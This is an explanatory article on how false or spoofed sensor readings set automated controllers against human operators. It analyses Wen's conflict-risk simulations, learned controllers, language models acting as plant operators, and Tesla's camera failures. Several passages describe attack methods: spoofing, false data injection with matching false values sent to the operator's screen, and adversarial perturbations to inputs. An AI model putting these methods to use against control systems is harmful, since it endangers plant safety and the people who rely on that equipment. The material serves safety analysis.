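# Faulty and falsified sensor readings as a cause of disagreement between automated controllers and human operators

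## What does it mean for a false reading to set a controller and an operator at odds?

An automatic controller uses sensor readings to hold a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank or the altitude of an aircraft, close to a chosen value. A human operator supervises most controllers in refineries, aircraft and cars, and can step in. The operator often has information the controller lacks, such as a second gauge, a view through a window, or a memory of the last time the instrument went wrong. When a sensor gives a false reading, the controller acts on it anyway, but the operator may not accept it, and the two can then work the same valve in opposite directions.

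Engineers who study instrument failure and ergonomists who study human error have long worked mostly separately. Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, a doctoral thesis on process plants, treats disagreement between controller and operator as a hazard in itself and provides terms for describing it.

### The control loop

Suppose a water tank 4 m high, with a cross-section of 10 square metres, is filled to 2 m. Water runs in through a valve at 0.05 cubic metres per second and runs out at the same rate, so the level stays constant. A transmitter converts the level into an electrical signal and sends this reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, here 2 m, and moves the inlet valve. The valve changes the inflow, which changes the level, and the transmitter sends the new reading to the controller in a repeating cycle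 called feedback control.

The level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the cross-section. If the cross-section is 10 square metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 0.01 cubic metres per second, the water rises 1 mm every second, or 6 cm a minute.

Most industrial controllers combine at least two kinds of correction. Proportional action corrects in proportion to the present error, the gap between setpoint and reading. Suppose the controller adds 0.05 cubic metres per second of inflow for each metre of error. At a reading of 1.9 m it adds 0.005, and the correction shrinks as the level recovers. On its own this leaves a gap. If a user downstream draws more water and the outflow rises to 0.06, the controller has to supply an extra 0.01 for good, and it can do that only while the error stays at 0.2 m, so the tank settles at 1.8 m. Integral action removes the gap by adding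 up the error over time and moving the valve for as long as any error remains. With E(t) for the error and two tuning constants, the whole rule is:

inflow = 0.05 + K₁ × E(t) + K₂ × (sum of E over time)

The true level does not appear in that rule. Integral action brings the *reading* to 2 m, and the water ends up at 2 m only if the transmitter is right.

The operator may learn the level from a different source than the controller does. In the oil-and-gas separator that Wen simulates, the controller gets the level from a pressure transmitter, while the operator reads a tubular gauge on the vessel. The example tank can have the same arrangement, with a glass tube on its side in which the water stands as high as it does in the tank. But an operator in a distant control room may see only the transmitter's reading on a screen.

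### How a reading goes wrong

L(t) is the true level, and C(t) is the reading that reaches the controller. Wen's thesis lists six common sensor faults, based on a 1989 paper by Yung and Clarke, and gives a formula for each. (The thesis calls the fifth fault "cyclic", but the formula for it adds a random error, so "erratic" describes it better.) The last column assumes that the display is connected to the transmitter and that the fault begins when the water is at 2 m.

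| Fault | Formula | What the level display shows at first |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | C(t) = 0 | A sudden drop to zero, then nothing |
| Open circuit | C(t) = ∞ | A jump to the top of the scale |
| Stuck | C(t) = L(t₀), the value when the fault began | A perfectly flat line at 2 m, without the usual ripple |
| Bias | C(t) = L(t) + Δ, with Δ constant | A step, say to 2.3 m, after which the line follows real changes 0.3 m too high |
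| Erratic | C(t) = L(t) + r, with r random | Jitter around the true level |
| Drift | C(t) = L(t) + g(t), with g changing over time | A slow creep that resembles a real change in level |

The formulas for the two electrical faults depend on the wiring. On the common 4–20 milliamp current loop, a broken wire takes the current to zero, and the display falls to the bottom of its scale instead of rising to the top. Either way, the operator sees an absurd number and has reason to doubt it. Stuck and drifting readings are harder to notice. On a steady tank, a stuck transmitter shows the same level as a healthy one to within a few millimetres of ripple. Drift can disappear from the display once the controller responds, because integral action offsets each small error in the reading by moving the real water level the other way. The display then stays near 2 m while the real level moves away from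 it.

Ageing, contamination, loss of power and changes in the surroundings cause sensor faults. Sand in crude oil, for example, can foul a level sensor.

People can produce the same errors on purpose. Spoofing means deliberately making a sensor or its data link report something false. For example, a person who raises the pressure in a level transmitter's sensing line makes it report more water than the tank holds. In a false data injection, the transmitter measures correctly, but the attacker alters the number on its way to the controller. Wen's thesis treats injected sensor data as having the same consequences as a sensor fault. This holds for the controller, because a reading of 2.5 m has the same effect on the valve whatever produced it. It holds less well for the operator because, unlike a fault, an attacker can choose the false value and when it appears. The attacker can also send a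 matching false number to the operator's screen.

### Observation, interpretation, action

Wen and co-workers define conflict as a difference in how the human operator and the automated system observe, interpret or act on one or more variables.

An observation conflict is a difference in what the two read. With H(t) for the operator's reading, the observation difference is

D(t) = C(t) − H(t)

If the transmitter reads 2.5 m and the glass tube reads 2.0 m, D is +0.5 m. Real instruments always differ a little, so the definition needs a threshold. The thesis sets it at one standard deviation of the normal fluctuation, which was 1 cm in its separator. This is tight, because if D follows a normal curve with that standard deviation, as the thesis assumes, two healthy readings would differ by more than the threshold about 32% of the time. Wen concedes that the limit may be strict but counts the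 sensitivity as an advantage because it gives early warning. An operator would probably disagree if the alarm went off that often with nothing wrong.

An interpretation conflict is a difference in what the controller and the operator take a reading to mean. The logic of a simple level loop fixes the meaning, so a reading above the setpoint calls for less inflow. The operator can consider other explanations, such as a fouled transmitter. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, writes each diagnosis as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and zeros for the rest. If the options are "level too high", "transmitter faulty" and "normal", the controller's list is (1, 0, 0) and a doubting operator's is (0, 1, 0). The difference, (1, −1, 0), is not zero, so there is a conflict. For degrees of doubt, Wen proposes cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts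 another. It is an odd measure of disagreement because it can be above zero when two parties agree completely. If both consider the same two explanations equally likely, for example, their cross-entropy is 0.69. There is also no instrument that measures an operator's probabilities, and Wen calls the human side of the process unknown.

An action conflict occurs when the controller and the operator do different things to the valve: the controller closes it and the operator opens it. Wen adds that the controller's priority over the valve must be equal to or higher than the operator's, because otherwise the operator can take over and end the conflict.

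Typically, the controller and the operator have different readings, which lead them to different diagnoses and then to opposed actions. The conflict can also begin with the diagnosis, when both have the same reading, or with their actions on the valve. An observation conflict can also end without an action conflict. In one of Wen's separator simulations, the operator notices the mismatch, flushes the sand out of the transmitter and never touches the control valve. When the two do act against each other, their actions change the level, which affects the next pair of readings.

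### What counts as "AI", and two older terms

In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) calls all of this "human-AI conflict", because a control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves the valve) already has the basic units of AI. By this definition, the control system at the example tank's inlet counts as AI. Wen classes ordinary process control, alarms and emergency shutdown systems as "Type A" AI, data-driven controllers as "Type B", and future systems that collaborate with people in both directions as "Type C".

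Many readers would not call a proportional-integral controller AI. The Chemical Engineer's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* contrasts modern AI, which predicts the most likely outcome from training data, with control loops and safety shutdowns, which have to be deterministic. Such a controller also seems to fall outside the definition in the EU's AI Act. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* lists, as one element of that definition, that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* reports that the European Commission excludes rule-based tools that lack the ability to learn. The boundary is disputed, though, and Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds the Commission's guidance contradictory on whether systems that follow rules written solely by people count as AI.

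Although Wen's separator experiments are presented as being about "human-AI conflict", they test a conventional feedback controller against a simulated operator. They are therefore evidence about conventional feedback controllers, and they leave open whether a learned system would behave the same way. Wen partly concedes that the name is inexact, remarking that "human-machine conflict" would be closer but would understate the machines' cognitive abilities.

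Aviation has two older terms for related problems. "Automation surprise" is the crew's experience when the automation does something they did not expect, and "mode confusion" is the mistaken belief that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Wen classes both as interpretation conflict, though neither requires a false reading, since a crew can lose track of the autopilot's mode while every sensor is working correctly. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers have recast mode errors as a form of conflict. It also cites a narrower definition from control theory, in which conflict lasts for as long as the human's control input is inconsistent with the one the machine expects. Under this definition, a controller and an operator with readings half a metre apart may not yet be in conflict if the operator has left the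 valve alone. Wen's wider definition is more useful for false readings because it includes the time before the operator acts, when somebody could still go and check the transmitter.

### Who has the false reading

Each reading is the true level plus some error. Let a be the error in the controller's reading and b the error in the operator's. The true level cancels:

D = (L + a) − (L + b) = a − b

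Wen derives the same result, with sensor faults and cyberattacks on the controller's side and human error and sabotage on the operator's.

Suppose only the controller receives a false reading. The transmitter reads 2.5 m while the tank and the glass tube stand at 2.0 m, so the controller cuts the inflow. The operator sees a correct level start to fall for no visible reason and is right to object. Wen repeatedly uses the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. A milder example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there while the driver can see that the road is empty. Wen's thesis cites a survey in which over 70% of respondents said they had experienced this at least once. Phantom braking usually causes no damage, so a conflict does not have to end in a failure.

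Now suppose that only the operator's source is false. The tank really has risen to 2.5 m, but sludge has blocked the glass tube, which still shows 2.0 m. The controller is correctly cutting the inflow, but to the operator it appears to be giving too little water to a tank that is exactly at its setpoint. If the operator opens the valve by hand, the water will rise closer to the rim. The two readings are still 2.5 and 2.0, and D is unchanged, so the operator can't tell from them which of the two situations this is. The operator's objection proves only that something is wrong, and finding out where takes a third piece of evidence.

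The controller and the operator can also disagree when both readings are true and identical. The tank stands at 2.4 m, the transmitter and the tube both show it, and the controller throttles the inlet, but the operator knows that a large draw-off will start in ten minutes and wants the extra water. Wen's thesis gives a more ordinary example in which a real deviation sets off an alarm and the controller responds, but the operator, who gets floods of alarms and regards most as a nuisance, does not. D is zero here and the sensors are fine, so inspecting them will not help.

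In the remaining case, both sides depend on one false source. If the operator's only view of the tank is a screen fed by the transmitter, then a equals b, and D is zero however large the error. The controller and the operator are both wrong, and a loss can occur without any disagreement between them. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy where a sensor on a milk container can falsely indicate that the container is empty. The operator presses a button to start the automatic flushing. If the operator does so because of a false alert, the system pumps detergent into the milk and ruins the batch.

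Operators may have a second source of information and not use it. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes* (2024) describes a plant with an ambiguous relief-valve indicator. The operators had not been trained to check it against a temperature reading, which was behind a seven-foot instrument panel.

This may be the most dangerous of the four cases, although that judgment rests on reasoning and not on a count of accidents. In the other three, somebody sees an unexplained valve movement or a number that does not fit, and has a reason to look further. Here the measure of conflict is zero, so a monitor that watched only for disagreement would find nothing wrong. Open conflict is also dangerous, and in one of Wen's simulations the opposed commands eventually break the valve, but an operator who is fighting the controller at least knows that there is a problem.

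## What happens in a tank when the level reading is false?

Suppose the level in the example tank is 2 m and a pump downstream draws 0.05 cubic metres per second, whatever the level. Under the rule given earlier, the controller corrects the inflow by 0.05 cubic metres per second for each metre of error. A false reading can empty this tank or overfill it, and the display may show no sign of either.

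### A jump, a stuck value and a drift

In the most conspicuous case, a fault sends the reading from 2 m to 4 m, the height of the rim. The error becomes −2 m, and proportional action alone takes 0.1 off an inflow of only 0.05, so the inlet shuts completely. The pump goes on drawing, the level falls by 5 mm a second, and the tank loses its 20 cubic metres of water in 400 s. (If the water ran out by gravity, the outflow would weaken as the level fell, and emptying would take 800 s.)

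An operator who can see the glass tube sees 2 m of water while the sensor reads 4 m, and a minute later the water is down to 1.7 m. That operator will want the inlet open while the controller holds it shut. An operator with only the screen sees a tank about to spill and a controller responding correctly, and may open a drain to help, which empties the tank sooner. This operator could still suspect the reading, because it stays at 4 m when the level should be falling with the inlet shut and the pump running.

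A stuck reading does no harm until something else changes. If the transmitter sticks at 2 m and the pressure in the supply main then rises so that the same valve opening passes 0.07 cubic metres per second, the level rises by 2 mm a second. With a working transmitter, proportional action would stop the rise at 2.4 m, where the error of 0.4 m cuts the inflow by the extra 0.02 cubic metres per second, and integral action would then bring the level back to 2 m. The stuck reading gives an error of zero, so neither action moves the valve. The tank has 2 m of room, so it overflows after 1,000 s.

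The valve's response depends on the exact value at which the reading sticks. At 1.99 m, integral action would keep accumulating a 1 cm error that adding water cannot reduce, and the valve would slowly open even if the supply did not change.

Drift is worse, because the controller overfills the tank. If the reading falls behind the true level by 1 mm every second, integral action adds water until the display returns to 2 m and then, after a short lag, holds it there by raising the true level 1 mm a second. This requires an inflow of 0.06 against an outflow of 0.05. The tank overflows after about 2,000 s, and the display shows 2 m for most of that time.

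With a purely proportional controller, a lasting error would keep the display at 1.8 m, and somebody might ask why. Integral action improves control in normal operation, but here it hides the fault by bringing the displayed level back to the setpoint.

Suppose the operator reads the tube after 300 s, finds 2.3 m, and reduces the inflow by 0.01 with a hand valve in the same pipe. The reading starts to sink below 2 m, and integral action opens the control valve until the inflow is restored. If the operator closes the hand valve further, the controller compensates again. The hand valve begins to have a lasting effect only when the control valve is fully open.

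In the stuck and drifting cases the difference between the two readings, D, passes Wen's threshold of 1 cm within 5 s and 10 s. Even an operator who reads the tube once every five minutes would find a gap of 60 cm or 30 cm at the first look, with 700 s or 1,700 s left to act. So there is plenty of time in this tank, provided that somebody has a second gauge and looks at it. (Many real tanks also have a separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet, which I have left out of the example.)

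### Three conflicts in a simulated separator

In 2022, Wen and five co-authors published a simulation, later the third chapter of the thesis, in which the operator always has a second gauge. It models a two-phase separator, a vessel where gas rises out of crude oil and the oil collects below. The model gives crude the density of water, so the separator behaves like a small water tank. It is 1 m high and 1 square metre in cross-section, with a setpoint of 0.5 m. A pressure transmitter gives the controller a level calculated from the weight of the liquid. The controller and the operator can move the control valve at the same time.

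The automation was represented by a PID controller, which has proportional and integral terms plus a derivative term that responds to how fast the error changes. A purely proportional controller stood in for the operator, so no person took part. The run lasted 3,000 s and included three faults, represented by ramps added to the signals.

The first fault starts at 500 s, when the transmitter's reading begins to climb by about half a millimetre a second. At 600 s it sets off an alarm, while the gauge looks normal. By 800 s the reading is about 15 cm too high. The operator, suspecting sand, flushes the transmitter at that point, and the reading is back to normal at 900 s. Wen writes that the real level stayed in its normal range throughout and that the fault did not activate the controller. This is hard to reconcile with feedback control, since a controller that acts on its reading should have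 cut the inflow long before 800 s.

At 1,200 s the reading starts to fall, and at 1,300 s there is another alarm. The gauge is falling too, but by a different amount. The operator looks for a failure and finds none. The controller opens the valve further and the operator tries to hold it back, so there is now an action conflict. At 1,600 s the operator discovers that the transmitter is wrong and resets it, and by 1,700 s the level is normal. (Why the gauge should fall is unclear. A transmitter that reads too low ought to make the controller overfill the vessel, as in the drifting tank.)

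In the third fault, the reading starts rising at 2,000 s and sets off an alarm at 2,060 s, while the gauge shows the level falling. The operator checks, finds nothing, and opens the valve while the controller closes it. They continue this way for more than seven minutes. At 2,500 s the valve breaks and opens fully, and at 2,520 s the oil overflows.

Wen points out that the operator dealt with the transmitter in the first two conflicts but only with the valve in the third. Checking the transmitter is sensible advice, and the drifting tank supports it, because adjusting the valve cannot correct a reading. But the advice did not come from the simulation's results, since a proportional controller cannot suspect sand or reset an instrument. The script determined that the operator would do so at 800 s and 1,600 s, but not after 2,060 s.

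The script also specified the broken valve, since none of the model's equations describes force or wear. The spill depends entirely on that breakage. A transmitter that reads too high makes a controller restrict the flow into the vessel, so without the breakage the danger was an empty separator. If the inlet valve had failed shut, as designers often arrange, the separator would have drained instead of overflowing.

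The vessel's stated dimensions do not balance either. Wen gives a maximum inflow of 1 cubic metre per second, a pipe cross-section of 0.005 square metres and a valve half open at the setpoint, so inflow there is 0.5 cubic metres per second. If the pipe is the outlet, oil standing 0.5 m above it leaves at about 3.1 m per second, so outflow is 0.016 cubic metres per second. Inflow would be about 32 times outflow, and the vessel would overflow in roughly a second. If the pipe is the inlet, the oil would have to travel through it at 100 m per second.

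This may not have invalidated the curves, because the simulation computed the level separately, using the transfer function 0.8/(2s² + s), in which the outflow does not depend on the level. By that formula, opening the valve from half to full would fill the remaining 0.58 m in about 3 s. At the stated maximum inflow, it would take 0.6 s. Both times are much shorter than the 20 s between the breakage and the spill.

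### From a gap between gauges to a risk

The study's main product is a set of formulas that turn D into a risk. F(x) is the share of a normal curve lying below x, where the curve has a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 1 cm. When D is between −σ and σ, the probability of conflict is zero. Above σ it is

P = (F(D) − F(σ)) / (F(Dmax) − F(σ))

Dmax is the largest possible difference, here the 1 m height of the vessel. Since F(σ) is 0.841 and F(Dmax) is 1 for all practical purposes, the formula reduces to P = (F(D) − 0.841) / 0.159. A mirror image of it covers negative differences. Severity and risk follow from P:

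S = the inverse beta function of P, with parameters 1 and 10

R = P × S

The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its inverse gives the value S below which a chosen share P of the distribution lies. With parameters 1 and 10, the inverse is S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). The first five columns below list the values Wen reports for the third conflict, and the last two show the severity recomputed from the rounded figures.

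| Time | D | P | S | R | S recomputed from P | S recomputed from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 s | 0.02 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 2,060 s | 0.04 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 2,080 s | 0.05 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 s | 0.30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rounding explains most of the mismatch. A severity of 0.50 needs a P of 0.999, and a severity of 0.77 needs a P of 0.9999996, with a D of about 5.3 cm. The arithmetic is therefore roughly sound, but the severity depends on the seventh decimal place of a probability. Nobody knows the errors of a real level gauge to that precision, and real instruments seldom follow a normal curve so far from its centre.

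### What the numbers measure

P is the share of positive differences above 1 cm between two healthy instruments that would be smaller than the observed difference. At 2,030 s, that share is 70%. P is not the chance that a conflict will occur, because by Wen's definition a conflict exists as soon as D exceeds σ, and at 2,030 s it already had. P is useful for detecting faults. If the normal curve holds, two healthy gauges would differ by 3.6 cm or more only about once in 3,000 readings, so a gap of that size is good evidence that one of them is wrong.

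The severity is harder to defend. In ordinary risk assessment, an engineer estimates separately how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Here S comes from P, which comes from D and σ. S does not depend on the distance from the oil to the rim, what the vessel holds, or who is standing next to it. The gap of 3.6 cm has a severity of 0.50. If the level normally fluctuated by 2 cm instead of 1 cm, the same gap in the same vessel would have a severity of 0.14. The parameters 1 and 10 are also assumptions, and with 1 and 100 the figure would be 0.07.

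In the example tank, with the reading stuck and the water rising 2 mm a second, the calculated risk reaches 0.5 after 18 s, more than 16 minutes before the tank overflows. It would take the same 18 s in a tank ten times as high. Without a second gauge, the calculated risk would stay at zero even while the tank overflowed.

Wen concludes from the table that a conflict can have severe consequences too quickly for the operator to respond, and compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Those accidents may well show that time can run out, but this simulation does not, because only the calculated risk rises quickly. The breakage came 440 s after the alarm at 2,060 s, and in the second conflict the operator needed 300 s after the alarm to find the fault.

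Wen also uses the slope of D to tell whether a conflict is getting worse or resolving. After the valve broke, D shrank to zero as oil filled the vessel. By Wen's rule, this means the conflict was resolving, but Wen acknowledges that the convergence is meaningless in this case.

The study does not test the thesis's larger claim, that conflict raises risk faster and further than a fault alone. It ran the third fault only with both the operator and the controller working the valve. Running the same fault with the operator doing nothing, and again with the operator in sole control, would have shown how much the conflict adds.

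Wen acknowledges that the study leaves out human error, because it is hard to predict and quantify, and covers only one variable. Wen suggests that later work should cover systems with many variables. Wen answers the objection that people read gauges less accurately than the model assumes by arguing that the inaccuracy is small compared with the fault. This is reasonable for a gap of 30 cm but less so for one just over 1 cm, where the method starts to count a conflict. Wen also writes that real cases for the method still need to be found, ideally before a conflict causes a catastrophe in the process industry.

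The formulas changed between papers. A study of a chemical reactor under cyberattack defines severity as the squared deviation of the control input. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen defines it as e^d − 1, where d is the distance between the two readings. This gives the gap at 2,080 s a severity of 0.05 instead of 0.77. The result also depends on the unit, so a gap of 0.30 m has a severity of 0.35, but the same gap written as 30 cm has a severity of about ten trillion. The new probability formula has P on both sides, presumably by a misprint. In the same paper, Wen calls it "still debatable" to express human observation, interpretation and action through the process variable, which all of these formulas do.

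### Putting a number on interpretation

Later studies used the same kind of separator. *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2023) used it to measure interpretation conflict, again with a PID controller representing the AI and a proportional controller representing the human. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) used it in proposing a model for resolving conflicts.

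The simulation ran without errors for 500 seconds, then added small random errors to the transmitter's output. From 1,001 s it also added larger ones to the operator's reading. From 1,501 s, false readings between 0.2 and 0.9 m, most often near 0.7 m, replaced the transmitter's output. About three-quarters of them were above the setpoint, so the controller cut the inflow and the real level fell, a milder version of the false overflow in the example tank. From 2,001 s a "logic error" scrambled the controller's proportional setting, normally 0.2, to values of up to 10. At 2,501 s the false readings stopped, but the tuning constant that represents the operator's "interpretation" rose from 0.2 to 1 to simulate a misunderstanding.

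Wen and colleagues list the probabilities of the possible interpretations for each side and use the cross-entropy of the two lists as the distance d between them. In their worked example, at 2,001 s, the controller's list is all zeros except for one entry of 0.000064, although the probabilities should add up to 1. The distance is 0.000023, against a maximum of 0.36.

Cross-entropy is infinite when two parties are each certain of a different answer, but the study's maximum is 36.04 for a list with one entry. The study divides this by the length of the list, which gives 0.36 for a hundred entries. Since 36.04 matches the negative logarithm of the rounding step in ordinary computer arithmetic, the software seems to have replaced zero with a tiny number, which set the maximum.

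The study's equation 14 turns the distance into a probability:

P = the inverse beta function of d/dmax, with parameters 20 and 1

At 2,001 s the distance is about 0.006% of the maximum, and the reported probability is 0.62. The arithmetic is correct. With parameters of 20 and 1, the function is the twentieth root of the distance as a fraction of its maximum, and the twentieth root of 0.000064 is 0.62. The problem is the choice of parameters, which Wen and colleagues introduce with the word "suppose" and do not fit to any data. These values push the probability past one half once the distance exceeds about a millionth of its maximum. If both parameters were 1, the probability at 2,001 s would be 0.006%.

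The severity, 2.46 at that moment, magnifies the effect. Once the distance passes that millionth, the formula raises e to the power of the hundredth root of the distance, and the hundredth root of almost any small number is close to 1. Severity therefore jumps from 1 to more than 2, then barely rises, reaching only 2.7 at the largest possible distance. Multiplying probability by severity gives a risk of 1.52, which is three times the study's alarm level of 0.5 and more than half the formula's maximum, even though the two lists are almost identical by the study's own measure.

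Wen and colleagues report that the risk stayed below 0.5 during the small measurement errors, rose sharply with the false readings, and rose further when the logic error was added. The ordering is plausible, but the alarm level separates the periods only because of the parameters chosen. They call measuring interpretation the most challenging part of the work because interpretation is intangible. They also acknowledge that the study has only one input and one output, and explain that they used a PID controller because it is still the usual choice in the process industries. They leave it as a hypothesis that a learned controller, or one that plans its moves with a predictive model, might respond differently to the same false readings.

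## Why do automated controllers and people go wrong in different ways?

Suppose the level transmitter on the example tank reports 4 m for one second while the water stands at 2 m. The controller shuts the inlet for that second, and the water level falls 5 mm. If the same spike returns every morning for a month, the controller shuts the inlet every morning. An operator would stop believing the spike after a few days, and might then be slow to act when the tank really was about to overflow.

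### Controllers with a fixed rule

The tank controller's rule has no term for the chance that a reading is wrong, so the transmitter's past faults don't affect how the controller sets the valve. The integral term keeps a running sum of past errors, but it includes false errors along with real ones. Manufacturers often add simple screening that rejects a signal if it falls outside the instrument's range or changes faster than the water level could. This screening detects a broken wire but not a slow drift.

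In return, the controller responds at its next sample, and an engineer can work out beforehand what it will do with any false reading. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), for example, simulates a chemical plant in which a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column then separates the liquids. One of the plant's eight proportional-integral loops holds the reactor at 3.0 bar by venting hydrogen.

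In one scenario, the pressure transmitter begins to read 1.2 bar too low, so the reading drops to 1.8 bar and the controller throttles the vent. Integral action would keep throttling it until the reading returned to 3.0 bar, when the true pressure would be 4.2 bar. But at a true pressure of 4.0 bar, a separate protective interlock stops the heating and opens the vents. The faulty transmitter would then show 2.8 bar, so an operator with no other instrument would see the plant dump its hydrogen while the pressure appeared slightly low.

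With nobody intervening, the simulated plant shut down a little over three hours after the fault began. What triggered the shutdown was too much liquid at the bottom of the column, a long way from the faulty transmitter. (With the heating off, less isopropanol reacts and more of it collects there, which is probably the link.)

### Learned controllers

A learned controller replaces the written rule with a function fitted to data, often a neural network. Engineers can train the network on records of past operation or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and the training makes those that score well more likely. A learned controller can use many inputs at once, and in principle it can learn that a level reading that stays perfectly constant usually means a stuck transmitter.

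It can do so only if the training data include stuck transmitters. If they contain only healthy readings between 1.5 and 2.5 m, the training does not determine what the network will do at 4 m, and two networks that agree closely within that range may give opposite commands there. The proportional rule may also be untested at 4 m, but it is a straight line that anyone can extend.

The training data can also contain the fault. Wen points out that biased sensor data produce a model that is biased from the start. If the transmitter read 0.3 m too high throughout the recorded year, the network learns the false level as normal, and the correct readings after a repair differ from its training data.

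Networks with many inputs have a further weakness, which a little algebra explains. Suppose small errors δ₁ to δₙ enter the n inputs, and the output changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose a controller computes a weighted sum of n sensor readings, where every weight has size w and every error has size ε. Random errors mostly cancel, so their total effect is typically about εw√n. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each error so that they all push the output the same way, which raises the effect to εwn. For a camera image of 10,000 pixels, these chosen errors move the output 100 times as far as random errors of the same size, which may be enough to turn "brake" into "continue". By 2017, researchers were using this method to sharply lower the scores of game-playing networks, with changes to the screen that a person would hardly notice.

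A controller with a single level reading is much less exposed, because the two effects are equal when n = 1. To move the valve a long way, an attacker therefore has to send a large false reading, which somebody may notice.

### Language models as operators

Engineers can keep the existing control loops and put a large language model above them, in the operator's role. Because the model generates text, it can read an alarm list and write a plan. Vyas and Mercangöz built their simulated plant to test this arrangement.

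In their framework, a statistical monitor compares 42 signals with their usual pattern. When the pattern breaks, a diagnosis step ranks the possible faults, a database of the plant's equipment supplies the options, and the language model writes a plan of at most three commands. The model can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or call for an auxiliary measure such as emergency cooling. It cannot switch off the interlocks. It also cannot recalibrate a transmitter or take one out of service, so it has no direct remedy for a false reading.

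The model could partly compensate for the pressure fault by lowering the setpoint. Returning the true pressure to 3.0 bar would require a setpoint of 1.8, but the permitted range is 2.5 to 3.4. At 2.5 the true pressure would settle at 3.7 bar, which is too high but below the interlock. A model that treated the low reading as correct might instead raise the setpoint. At 3.4 the controller would drive the true pressure toward 4.6 bar.

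Much therefore depends on the diagnosis, which was harder than detection. In a separate test, the monitor confirmed the pressure fault within a minute because the reading no longer fitted the other measurements. At the first detection in each of 20 scenarios, a simple rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did so in 15. The faults they confused included a biased pressure reading and a restricted vent, which have similar early symptoms.

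Vyas and Mercangöz ran the 20 scenarios with four language models and five ways of checking a plan before carrying it out. The ADMIT checks are fixed rules that require a plan to cite recorded evidence, name the hazard and follow the plant's procedures. The digital twin is a copy of the simulation that runs each plan 30 minutes ahead. Without a language model, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. The table gives the number of shutdowns with a language model. In the first column of results, the model could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it acted only on new events.

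| Check on the plan | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ADMIT rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The best combinations kept the plant running in 15 of 20 scenarios and the worst in 5, compared with 2 when no language model was used. The false pressure reading occurs alone in one scenario and with other faults in four more. Vyas and Mercangöz do not describe the commands the models gave when it occurred alone. The plant probably kept running in most runs of that scenario, because it is not among the seven they list as particularly difficult, in which the plant shut down with most combinations. All seven involve a loss of condenser cooling or a leaking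 drum.

The test conditions were easier than those in a real plant, especially for dealing with false readings. The interlocks and the digital twin both use the true state of the simulated plant, so the faulty transmitter could not affect them. A twin in a real plant would have to estimate the pressure from instruments, including the faulty one. The ADMIT rules sensibly exclude the language model's own diagnosis as evidence but allow current measurements, so the false pressure presumably counts as trusted.

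The simulated clock also stopped while the language model worked. With Mistral 7B and the digital twin, a decision took 405 seconds on average. The plant shuts down about 414 seconds after the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, and in a test the monitor took up to two minutes of that time to confirm the failure. If the clock had kept running, the plan would have come too late. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance.

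Asking the model to review its own plan made matters worse in two of the five columns and helped in one. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the planning and reviewing calls may share errors, much as two screens connected to one transmitter on a tank would both show the same faulty reading.

Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with sensors. When the drum that collects condensed liquid began to leak, GPT-5 nano with no check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out still more liquid. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, instead of about 36. In further trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini repeatedly proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was emptying, even though their instructions included the relevant levels. A tired operator might make this kind of mistake, but the tank's fixed loop would not, because it does not choose between competing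 explanations. Replacing the operator with a language model therefore seems to bring back the ability to interpret what is happening in the plant, but also the risk of misinterpreting it.

### Cameras that lose sight of the road

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system in which Tesla's software steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver supervises. A camera facing a low sun still delivers images at the usual rate. If glare has washed out the car ahead, the software may receive an image with no car in it, much as it would on an empty road. To tell the two situations apart, it has to estimate from the image itself how much of the scene is missing. FSD's degradation detection system is meant to do this.

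The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system since October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary at the close of the preliminary stage, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

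Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

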